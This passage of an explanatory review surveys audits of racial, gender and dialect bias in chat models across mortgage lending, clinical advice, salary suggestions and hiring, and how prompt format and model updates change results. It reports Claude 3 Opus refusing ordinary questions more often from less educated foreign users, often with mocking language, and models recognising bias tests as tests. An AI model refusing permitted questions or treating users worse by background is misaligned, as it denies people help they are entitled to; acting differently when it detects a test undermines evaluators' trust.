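When Bowen and colleagues again stated applicants' race but told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" in each decision, the approval gap disappeared and the interest gap fell from 0.35 to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap. A similar instruction did not remove the preference for minority teachers that Gaebler and colleagues found in GPT-3.5, so a lender or employer would need to test such instructions on its own task.

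Bowen and colleagues checked whether the higher rates reflected a real difference in risk, using 1,000 approved loans with actual credit scores and repayment records. When the prompt omitted race, GPT-4 Turbo suggested rates 0.30 percentage points higher for Black borrowers, but nearly all of this gap disappeared after adjustment for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. When the prompt included the borrower's true race, a gap of 0.43 points remained after the same adjustment. Real lenders showed no significant gap after adjustment, and Black borrowers were not significantly more likely to fall behind on payments.

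Bowen and colleagues conclude that the model's extra charge probably wouldn't maximize profit, but the evidence on repayment is weak. The adjusted difference in delinquency has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and only about 10% of all borrowers fell behind, so the data can't rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

Later mortgage audits found smaller gaps or none. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), racial differences in interest rates were generally smaller when the prompt described the applicant more fully than when it gave little beyond a credit score. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) compared 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name. They found no racial gap in approvals by Google's Gemma 3 12B. They also repeated their main tests on two other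 small, downloadable models.

### Patient descriptions, diagnoses and treatment plans

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases in health care* (2024), Zack, Lehman and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4 to describe patients with each of 18 diagnoses. They also tested its diagnoses and treatment plans for patients of different races and genders. GPT-4 produced stereotyped patients who did not reflect the variety of people who have each condition, according to Young and Matthews. It also recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups, as Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*.

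A stereotyped description could mislead a student who learns from it, while a missing scan affects a particular patient's care. The stereotyped descriptions resemble the résumés that GPT-3.5 invented in Armstrong and colleagues' audit, where it assigned occupations by race and gender.

For some medical outputs it is hard to say which group is better off. Young and Matthews cite work by Yang and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 projected higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. A longer stay could mean more generous care or a worse illness. Omar and colleagues report that in the same work, GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted death for 56.5% of White patients and 62.3% of Black patients.

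Omar and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of demographic bias published up to July 2024 and reported that 22 found some bias, including 10 of the 11 that examined race or ethnicity. The second figure looks too high, because their summary table lists at least two of those 11 as finding no significant racial bias. They also warn that studies without a positive finding are less likely to be published. The review also covers several older kinds of language model, so it can't give a rate for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

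In *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, Hanna, Wakene and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 directly and found almost no differences by patients' race or ethnicity. They took data from 100 hospital encounters of patients with HIV and changed only the stated race or ethnicity. They asked these two models and two others, from Google and Meta, to write discharge instructions, then compared the instructions' tone, readability, word choice and number of named things, such as places or organizations.

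Only GPT-4's count of named things differed significantly across the four groups (p = 0.047), and no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Hanna and colleagues report 28 such tests, so one or two significant results would be expected by chance.

Hanna and colleagues could have missed small differences because their statistical tests compared the groups as a whole instead of matching the four versions of each patient. More importantly, they did not compare the medical advice, and two sets of instructions can be equally friendly and readable while recommending different care.

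### The 2026 audit of pain management

Black and other minority patients in the United States receive less pain treatment than White patients, and this disparity is documented well enough to make pain a useful test. Young and Matthews tested whether models repeat the pattern, using 24 configurations of 17 models. A configuration is one model at one setting, for example with step-by-step reasoning on or off. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini but not GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo.

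All 24 configurations assessed six short cases that Young and Matthews had prepared, and 17 configurations also assessed 50 cases that a clinician had written for Q-Pain, an earlier dataset. Each case appeared with all eight combinations of four races and two sexes, which were either stated or implied by a name. For the Q-Pain cases, the models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and answered whether to offer an opioid and at what dose.

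In a pilot, when the case included the patient's own pain rating, two models repeated that number every time and two others did so in most responses. An audit with those prompts would have found no disparity because the models were hardly assessing the patient. Young and Matthews replaced the rating with a description of how the patient behaved.

Of 1,386 comparisons with a White man, none remained significant after correction across the whole study. Six were significant under a less strict correction within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients whose race the prompt had stated. In these six, models rated Black patients' pain up to 0.17 points higher or offered them an opioid about 10 percentage points more often. The shift towards higher pain ratings for Black patients was weaker when names indicated race, so the audit gives no sign of a bias that appears with names but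 not with stated race.

The evidence for equal treatment is stronger for pain ratings than for opioid offers. On the 50 Q-Pain cases, Young and Matthews could rule out differences in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point. For opioid offers, they could rule out a gap of more than five percentage points in only 170 of 238 comparisons. Nine of the 17 configurations offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so another group could hardly be offered one more often. Because the clinician's reference answer was a low-dose opioid in every case, the audit can't show whether models are quicker to suspect some patients when an opioid is the wrong treatment.

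The recommended dose depended far more on the model than on the patient's identity. For patients described as White men, one model recommended the high dose in 6% of responses and another in 93%.

### Models, tasks or statistics

Newer models are one possible reason for the null result. Q-Pain found significant differences in treatment by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate the post-training used in chat models. Young and Matthews used 50 of the same cases with current models and found no such disadvantage. They suggest that post-training removed the most direct form of the bias, but they also changed the prompts and the statistics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing models.

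The gap in loan approvals did not shrink with every new release. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap fell from 32 percentage points in its 2023 release to 8 in its 2024 release. But GPT-4's 2023 release had no gap, while GPT-4 Turbo, released later, had one of 8.5 points.

GPT-4's disparities varied by medical task. It invented stereotyped patients and recommended imaging unequally, but another study that Young and Matthews cited found that race and sex did not affect its pain ratings or opioid recommendations in 40 real cases. Describing a patient from only a diagnosis leaves more room for stereotypes than rating a patient whose symptoms are already in the prompt. Current models still show disparities in some medical tasks. In an audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews found that between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions in five commercial models changed when they swapped the patient's gender, though some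 of those decisions would have changed without the swap.

GPT-4 Turbo's 8.5-point gap in mortgage approvals when race is stated would remain statistically significant even under the strictest usual correction for 1,386 comparisons. That correction requires a gap about four times its standard error, and this gap is 17 times its standard error. When names are used instead of a stated race, the 1.3-point approval gap is less than three times its standard error and would not remain significant after the correction, but the interest gap would.

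An audit with 50 cases could easily miss an effect as small as 1.3 points. Vohra and Ravikiran (*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, 2026) tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the name, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Like Tripathy and Buckmann, they did not state the applicant's race. GPT-4 Turbo's gap was already much smaller when names were used to indicate race, so neither 2026 audit shows whether newer models would still penalize a mortgage applicant whose file states that they are Black.

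## How the user's name and variety of English change the answer

A chat model can infer a user's gender, race or background from a stored name, what the user says about themselves, or how they write. When OpenAI changed only the stored name, its models' answers rarely differed in a stereotyped way. Outside researchers who varied the writing or added a personal description found larger differences in some models, but they often had less control over what else changed.

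### Two names on the same request

Eloundou and colleagues began with requests that ChatGPT subscribers typed between late 2023 and January 2024. They used a language model to sort the requests into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, and kept about 1.1 million. They then generated answers to the same request under different stored names, using six OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

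GPT-4o was the model judge. It was given a request and two answers, without the users' names, and decided whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype and, if so, which answer would go to the woman and which to the man. In an earlier attempt, Eloundou and colleagues had told the model judge which answer went to which group. The judge then called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the groups.

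On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest when users asked for a story. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the worst model tested, had a rate above 2% on stories, while the other five stayed below 1% on every task. A model has to make up many details in a story, as GPT-3.5 did in the résumés it wrote for Armstrong and colleagues.

GPT-4o mini's stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's Memory as when it came from custom instructions, a profile that users write themselves. ChatGPT adds a note that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may be one reason for the lower rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo predated Memory, so its results cover only names in custom instructions.

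Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers, including their accuracy and clarity, and found no significant difference by gender or race. Style differed slightly. GPT-4o picked the answer given to the user with a woman's name as the simpler one in 52.1% of pairs, counting ties as half, but human raters often disagreed with its choices.

OpenAI was also able to compare its models before and after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred answers. In four models, gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common before this stage as after it. The comparison shows that post-training can reduce a bias, but not whether Gaebler and colleagues were right to suspect that it can also overcorrect one.

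### Where the model judge agreed with people

Eloundou and colleagues checked the model judge by having people rate pairs of answers to publicly available requests. The table compares the people's ratings with the model's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly.

| Stereotype | Correlation with human ratings | Pairs rated in the same direction |
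|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

The direction matters less when a rating is close to zero, as many were, but the weak correlation for Hispanic names is a serious problem. The model judge detected fewer racial than gender stereotypes in most domains, perhaps partly because it missed racial stereotypes that people would notice. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached a correlation of 0.69 for Hispanic names and came close to GPT-4o on the others, so it might have been a better judge of race.

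OpenAI audited its own product, using private chats and one of its own models as the judge. Using private chats made the requests realistic but prevents outsiders from repeating the audit on the same data. OpenAI published the instructions needed to run a similar test with custom instructions and public requests.

OpenAI's public summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), gives a top rate of around 1% for older models. That figure is for whole domains, such as entertainment, and is lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate for stories alone. OpenAI also says the method is now part of its standard evaluations.

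### Ten varieties of English

Swapping a name leaves the user's writing unchanged. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore can't detect bias that arises because groups write differently or ask about different things.

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, collected messages written by native speakers of ten varieties of English: Standard American, Standard British, African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reply to about 50 messages in each variety, all on everyday subjects such as travel or family news.

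The replies were mostly in standard American English. Fleisig and colleagues counted how often ten distinctive features of each variety appeared, such as a local word or a way of forming questions. The replies to American messages contained 78% as many of these features as the messages did, compared with 16% for Indian English and 2% for Jamaican English. British spelling appeared in 45% of the British messages but about 5% of the replies.

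A Jamaican user may not mind a reply in standard English, so such replies alone don't show harm. Fleisig and colleagues therefore had native speakers of each variety rate replies on five-point scales. The table compares average ratings for the eight other varieties with those for standard American and British English.

| Quality of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|
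| Demeaning | 25% higher |
| Stereotyping | 19% higher |
| Condescending | 15% higher |
| Respectful | 10% higher |
| Natural | 8% lower |
| Understands the message | 9% lower |

These percentages are relative differences in average ratings, not shares of replies that contained a stereotype. If replies to the standard varieties averaged 2 out of 5 for stereotyping, a 19% difference would put replies to the other varieties at about 2.4. African American English was an exception because its speakers did not rate the replies as more stereotyping. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that raters may have found standard English more respectful, which would explain how replies could seem both more respectful and more condescending.

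Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to imitate the writer's style made some of these problems worse. Ratings for stereotyping rose by 9% and ratings for comprehension fell by 6%. GPT-4's imitations scored 10% higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo's for comprehension and 6% higher for warmth, but also 18% higher for stereotyping. One Singaporean rater found a reply's exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy".

With GPT-4, stereotyping increased by 39% for the standard varieties and 14% for the others. The gap narrowed only because stereotyping rose more in replies to American and British writers. Fleisig and colleagues tested GPT-4 only with the instruction to imitate, so their results don't show how it would treat a Jamaican or Indian user who just asked a question.

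The messages also differed in more than their variety of English. The Indian and Nigerian messages came from personal letters, the American and British ones from Reddit, and the Singaporean ones from text messages. Each variety also had its own raters, who may have used the scales differently. Some of the difference in ratings could come from the subject of the messages or from the raters, though it is hard to see why either would make replies seem more condescending for all eight varieties.

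### The same task in native and non-native English

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) controlled the content better in *Native Design Bias*. They gave 124 native and non-native English speakers a set of tasks and the output each prompt should produce, and asked them to write the missing part of the prompt. The resulting 12,519 prompts differed in wording but had the same purpose. The researchers ran them on five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

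| Share of correct answers | Native writers | Non-native writers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, tasks with one right answer | 82% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, tasks with one right answer | 94% | 93% |
| GPT-3.5, rating a food review | 76% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, rating a food review | 77% | 84% |

On tasks with one right answer, native writers had an advantage of about one percentage point, which was statistically significant for GPT-4o but not for GPT-3.5. On food reviews, where the model had to infer the writer's intended rating, non-native writers did better. When GPT-4o misread a native writer's review, it chose too high a rating about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for non-native writers. Reusens and colleagues attribute this to cultural differences.

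The models' outputs also scored higher for non-native writers when the task was to write or paraphrase text, but this result is harder to interpret. Reusens and colleagues scored each output by its similarity to what the same model had written in response to the original prompt. In the paraphrasing task, non-native writers had stayed closer to the original wording, which could raise the similarity scores without making the outputs better.

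Telling a model whether the writer was a native speaker sometimes affected its answers more than the writing itself did. When Reusens and colleagues correctly gave GPT-3.5 this information, the gap in its scores favoring native writers on tasks with one right answer grew from one point to three. GPT-4o's gap stayed at one point. With Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the score for non-native writers fell from 87% to 63%, and the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Indonesian.

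The researchers then gave the models false labels for the writers. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 63% for the native writers, whom the prompt described as non-native, and 87% for the non-native writers, so the label must have caused the drop. Most of the writers reported advanced English, so these results provide little evidence about users who struggle to write in English.

### Users who describe themselves

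Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested how GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answer less fluent and less educated users by placing a short user biography before each question. One biography describes Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling and writes in simple, imperfect English. The questions were multiple choice, with 817 on common misconceptions and 1,000 on school science.

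GPT-4 answered 81% of the misconception questions and 96% of the science questions correctly when the prompt included no user biography. In the main test, it did significantly worse on misconceptions for less educated users, but its small drop on science was not significant. MIT News' *Study*, the university's account of the work, overstates GPT-4's science result by reporting significant drops for all three models on both sets of questions.

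Two further tests suggest that GPT-4's accuracy depends on the details of the biography. With one set of biographies of less educated users from the United States, Iran and China, it scored between 93% and 94% on science, significantly below its usual 96%. In another set, Poole-Dayan and colleagues changed the education level but kept the hobbies and other details the same. With these, GPT-4 scored 96.2% for the less educated American and 95.4% for the less educated Iranian, neither of which was significantly lower than usual.

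Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no user biography. GPT-4 refused only 0.03% of questions from the same users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. In one, Claude wrote in simple English about life "in my village", as if it were playing the person in the biography, which may reflect confusion about its role rather than contempt for the user.

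Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a language model to write most of these biographies and acknowledge that the results may be caricatures. Few people introduce themselves with a biography before asking a science question, but a chatbot with memory could gather similar facts over many conversations.

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues looked for subtler differences in career advice. They put a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before each of 30 requests, using eight combinations of age, gender and origin. Neither gpt-4-0125-preview nor Llama 3.1 70B refused any of the requests. But GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger men than with older women born in the United States.

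This finding is based on very few hedging words. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues define their measure as hedging words per 100 words, but every average they publish is a whole number divided by 30, so the figures appear to be counts per reply. If so, younger US-born men received 22 hedging words across 30 replies, and older US-born women received 12. The averages also differed more by age (0.68 for younger people and 0.48 for older people) than by gender (0.61 for men and 0.54 for women).

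The difference between those two groups had a p-value of 0.012. But eight identities make 28 pairs, and a strict correction for that many comparisons would require a p-value below 0.002. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues did not make this correction and describe the results as exploratory. It is also unclear whether more hedging is worse, since cautious career advice may be more accurate.

### Cues in real conversations

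Most users don't write a biography or state their race. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chat models, from a dataset that records each person's gender, ethnicity and age. They placed a whole conversation before a new question, as though the same user had asked it, and compared the answers across groups. They tested Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, but no OpenAI model.

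The new questions asked for a starting salary or a yes-or-no answer, for example on whether to see a doctor about a symptom. Llama 3's probability of saying yes differed significantly between Black and White users on just under half of the medical questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

The direction of the differences varied by subject:

- **Salary:** both models suggested less for non-White users than for White users with the same qualifications, and Llama 3 suggested more for women than for men. The largest average difference was just over $400.
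- **Medical advice:** both models were generally more likely to tell non-White users to seek help, except those of mixed ethnicity. Qwen3 was less likely to tell non-binary users to do so than men.
- **Legal rights:** Qwen3 gave Black users answers that favoured their side more often than it did for White users. Llama 3 did the same for women compared with men.
- **Government benefits:** both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified, although gender has no bearing on eligibility.

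Kearney and colleagues chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. A small cue can easily change an uncertain answer, so the share of affected questions would probably be lower in ordinary use. The conversations are much more realistic than invented biographies, but the results don't show whether grammar, topic or an explicit statement of identity changed the answer. Users chose their own topics, and some may have stated their identity outright. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, so the comparison between Black and White users is also largely a comparison between Africans and people from elsewhere.

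### Why a low stereotype rate doesn't rule out worse answers

OpenAI's rate of less than 0.1% could be correct even if people who write in Indian or Jamaican English get worse replies. If a model's replies are condescending to anyone who writes in Jamaican English, swapping the user's name would show no difference, because the replies would be equally condescending under both names. The comparison would also miss a stereotype that appears in every answer. Fleisig and colleagues' raters could notice both problems because they judged each reply by itself.

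The overall rate also averages over many requests where a name could hardly affect the answer. If 1% of chats asked for a story, 2% of those produced a stereotype, and no other chats did, the overall rate would be 0.02%. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly to write children's stories would need the 2% figure.

Many of the other differences would not count as harmful stereotypes. A model judge comparing two salary suggestions $400 apart, or a right and a wrong answer about chemistry, would be unlikely to label the difference a stereotype. Eloundou and colleagues did check answer quality separately, but they changed only names and tested only GPT-4o mini.

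The evidence of worse treatment is stronger for GPT-3.5 Turbo than for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest stereotype rate in OpenAI's audit, and speakers of eight varieties of English found its ordinary replies more condescending. GPT-4 lost a few points of accuracy with some biographies and none with others, and its extra hedging may be due to chance. But none of these researchers had people rate GPT-4's ordinary replies to the same request in several varieties of English, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 was less condescending to those speakers.

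## How question format and model version change the verdict

Audits that use English prompts can reach different results because researchers ask the model to judge people in different ways or test different versions of it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested both explanations. Switching from ratings to rankings made less difference in current models than an earlier experiment had suggested. But for some models, repeating an audit under the same model name a year later, or even five weeks later, gave a different result.

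### Rating one at a time or ranking side by side

In the earlier experiment, Martin Lukk had models decide who should get charitable aid. As Vohra and Ravikiran describe it, the models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but ranked some minority applicants lower when they compared requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

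The study used 12 invented applications in each field and combined each one with 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two genders. It sent 40,726 requests to one model from each of five companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in sets of four.

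Four identical applications under four names are obviously a test of bias, so Vohra and Ravikiran also built disguised sets in which the applications differed in quality. Across these sets, each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each list position, so neither quality nor position could explain a difference in average rank between races.

The reversal did not appear. In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points above White applicants with the same application, about half the 0.090-point advantage in the charity experiment. The difference was 0.045 points in lending and 0.003 in triage. In the disguised hiring sets, Black applicants ranked 0.008 positions higher than White applicants, which is almost no difference. The share of applicants who received a yes in hiring differed by 0.2 percentage points.

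Even if the reversal had been real, it would not have explained why the résumé audits of GPT-3.5 conflict. Three of the four had the model score one applicant at a time, and their results on race still differed.

### What the null results exclude

To show that a gap is absent, an auditor has to name a size that would matter and check whether the data rule it out. Vohra and Ravikiran used the sizes from the charity experiment, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The ranking figure was the penalty for Asian applicants.

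| Field | Rating gap of 0.090 points | Ranking gap of 0.067 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Lending | Ruled out | Not ruled out (the test could reliably detect only gaps of 0.132 or more) |
| Triage | Ruled out | Not ruled out (the test could reliably detect only gaps of 0.232 or more) |

In the hiring data, any difference between Black and White applicants is at most 0.084 rating points or 0.052 positions. Vohra and Ravikiran had to add 600 disguised sets to their original 150 to get the second figure, and they did so after seeing the first results. They disclose this and exclude the extra data from the 36 planned comparisons.

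They also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to check that their analysis would find them. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. When the planted disparity was 0.10 or 0.05, it couldn't distinguish the result from zero. The analysis can therefore find large disparities, but this check doesn't show that it can find gaps as small as the ones in dispute.

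Vohra and Ravikiran reran the charity materials on the same five models. Both effects were in the published direction, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Their rankings allowed ties while Lukk's forced an order, which may explain part of the original reversal. Their findings cover only names, 12 applications per field and models from 2026.

### Gaps that come from the test

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised sets, being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 positions. That equals 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The uncertainty range for the difference includes zero, so the two effects are comparable and list position did not have a reliably larger one. Rozado also found that models preferred the candidate listed first. *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, the title of Vohra and Ravikiran's paper, overstates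 their results, because all three formats led to the same conclusion about race and gender.

Showing the models identical applications side by side was useless as a test for bias. The models gave all four the same rank every time, whether the names signalled different races or the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When Vohra and Ravikiran later showed the models these requests and asked what they were for, 89% of the answers described a test of fairness or bias, and the rate was the same for the hobby sets. The models may have ranked the applications equally because they recognized a test, or simply because the applications were identical.

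Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly reported a false finding. They reworded the instructions for a subset of the hiring applications, and one rewording seemed to produce a penalty of 0.32 points for Black applicants. But the schedule for this subset had accidentally given Black names to weaker applications. Under the original wording, these averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the two groups on the same applications, the penalty fell to 0.01 points. The apparent penalty was about seven times as large as the rating advantage they measured in hiring.

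### One salary question, four versions of ChatGPT

How a user asks can still matter. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan, Wang and Lo asked four versions of ChatGPT to suggest an opening offer for a recent graduate whom Google was hiring as a programme manager. They wrote half of the prompts as the graduate and half as the hiring manager, and varied the graduate's pronouns, university and degree subject. This gave 7,600 different prompts, and they sent each one 13 times to each version.

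| Version | Men minus women, graduate asks | Men minus women, manager asks | Average effect of naming a historically Black college |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | $847 | $331 | −$2,487 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | $783 | −$339 | −$1,045 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | $1,324 | $132 | +$404 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | $809 | −$551 | −$299 |

The last column averages the published effects of six colleges, each compared with a prompt that named no university.

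All four versions suggested more for men when the graduate asked. When the manager asked, Geiger and colleagues found no significant difference between "he" and "she" in any version. If an auditor had tested only one of the two prompts, their conclusion about gender would have depended on which one they chose. But the prompts also signalled gender differently. The graduate declared "My pronouns are she/her", while the manager wrote "She has a bachelor's degree", so the declaration itself may have caused some of the gap.

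The model version mattered more when the prompt named a college. Naming a historically Black college lowered the suggested salary in both releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo but raised it slightly in GPT-4 Turbo. This is weaker evidence about race than results based on names would be, because colleges also differ in prestige.

Versions differed most in how high their suggestions were overall. When Geiger and colleagues ran the test in June 2024, ChatGPT switched users to GPT-3.5 Turbo after they reached their GPT-4o quota. For a graduate, that switch lowered the average suggestion by $30,426, about 23 times the largest gender gap in the table. Two users could therefore get very different advice for a reason unrelated to their gender, and researchers who mixed versions in an audit could mistake this for bias. Geiger and colleagues give smaller differences between versions in their discussion than in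 their tables, but the tables are consistent with one another.

### The same audit five weeks and a year later

Geiger and colleagues compared model versions with different names, whereas Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated an audit under the same model names. The audit gave models from five companies a start-up pitch and a profile of the founder, then asked whether to invest and how much. The profiles combined 36 founder names with six universities, three of them elite. Each model received each of the 216 profiles 25 times, for 5,400 decisions per model in each run.

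Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. The table compares the last two runs, about five weeks apart, for the five models that kept the same name. The figures are differences in the amount invested, measured in standard deviations.

| Model | Elite university, September | Elite university, October | Women minus men, September | Women minus men, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
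| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Large | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The first three models showed no change that remained significant after correction, but Claude did. The extra money it gave founders from elite universities nearly doubled, from about €37,000 to about €71,000, and its preference for women also grew. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite universities halved, but Facchini doesn't treat this as an established change. That preference had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run, so the model may simply be unstable.

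The audit repeated the test only once per model, so it can't show how much Claude normally varies between runs. It also can't show that Anthropic changed anything. A company can change the computers a model runs on, its safety filters or its default settings without changing the model or its name, and Facchini found that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge such changes.

GPT-4.1 was the only model that Facchini could test under the same name a year apart. Both runs used OpenAI's dated version, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and identical prompts. Taken together, the effects of gender, origin and university differed significantly between the two runs (p = 0.005). The preference for elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and an advantage of 0.30 for French names over White American ones disappeared. None of these changes was significant on its own once Facchini treated the founder's name as the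 unit of analysis.

The direction of the bias was more stable than its size. Across all 16 runs on this pitch, the models gave more money to women and to founders from elite universities. But the form of a stable preference can change between model versions. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its 2026 successor 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, the gap in the amount shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000, so an auditor who checked only those amounts would have concluded that the bias had mostly gone.

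This matters for regulation because New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool as evidence for up to a year. None of the companies Facchini examined promises to keep a model available for a year, or to give a year's notice before retiring it.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo

Researchers can no longer repeat most audits of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's standard API. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the date when the remaining versions of both models, including customers' fine-tuned versions, would stop accepting requests through that API. By mid-November, neither model was on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with both having closed on schedule.

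| Version | Audited by | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-1106-preview | Salinas and colleagues | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | Bowen and colleagues | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Armstrong and colleagues | 28 September 2026 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | Geiger and colleagues | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | Geiger and colleagues | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Facchini | 14 January 2027 |

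OpenAI also lists gpt-4-1106-preview under 23 October, so the model's exact shutdown date is uncertain. The company offers some customers dedicated access after a shutdown, but an outside researcher can't count on getting it.

Researchers can still reanalyse saved answers from these models, but they can't ask them new questions. The best way to find out why résumé audits of GPT-3.5 disagree would be to run one set of résumés with all four prompts, but this is no longer possible through the standard API. Downloadable models such as Llama don't have this problem, because a researcher can keep a copy.

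Results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo also don't carry over to the replacements OpenAI recommended, GPT-5.6 Sol for GPT-4 users and GPT-5.6 Terra for GPT-3.5 Turbo users. Sol gave the least stable results in Facchini's audit. Terra rated Black applicants slightly above White ones in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured White names in Gao and colleagues' audit. An employer who followed OpenAI's recommendation would need a new audit.

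### Names, cases and repeated prompts

One way to make it less likely that an auditor mistakes chance for bias is to use several names per group and repeat the analysis without each name in turn. If a single name caused the gap, leaving it out would shrink or remove the gap. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with all 40 of their names, and none of their main estimates moved by more than 0.02.

Repeating a prompt adds no new cases, so the auditor also has to base the sample size on cases rather than runs. Young and Matthews therefore averaged the differences within each medical case before comparing groups. Their six short cases were too few for this comparison. If a patient's race has no effect, each case is equally likely to favour either group, which gives 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns. Only two of these patterns have all six cases favouring the same group, so the smallest possible p-value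 is 2/64, or 0.031. Young and Matthews compared seven identities with White men, and the usual correction for seven tests requires a p-value below about 0.007. No result from the six cases could have met that standard, so they relied mainly on the 50 cases from Q-Pain.

The statistical significance of Facchini's result for French names depends on the unit of analysis. The disappearance of the French advantage had a corrected p-value below 0.001 when Facchini counted each of the 5,400 decisions per run as a separate observation, but 0.131 when the unit was the founder's name. There were only six French names and six White American ones, and thousands of repetitions can't show how the model would treat other names.

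The noise floor, the share of answers that differ between identical runs, depends on how often the model answers yes. If the probability of a yes is p, two independent runs differ with probability 2p(1 − p). For a model that approves 90% of men, that is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Young and Matthews cite a test of six models in which the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

But comparing the share of changed answers with this floor can hide a real gap. Suppose the same model approves 85% of women, which gives a floor of 25.5% for them. Swapping the gender will change 22% of answers, which looks like noise because it falls between the two floors. But only the man is approved in 13.5% of pairs and only the woman in 8.5%, and the difference is the true gap of five percentage points. An auditor therefore needs to report which way the answers changed as well as how many did.

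### How small a gap an audit can detect

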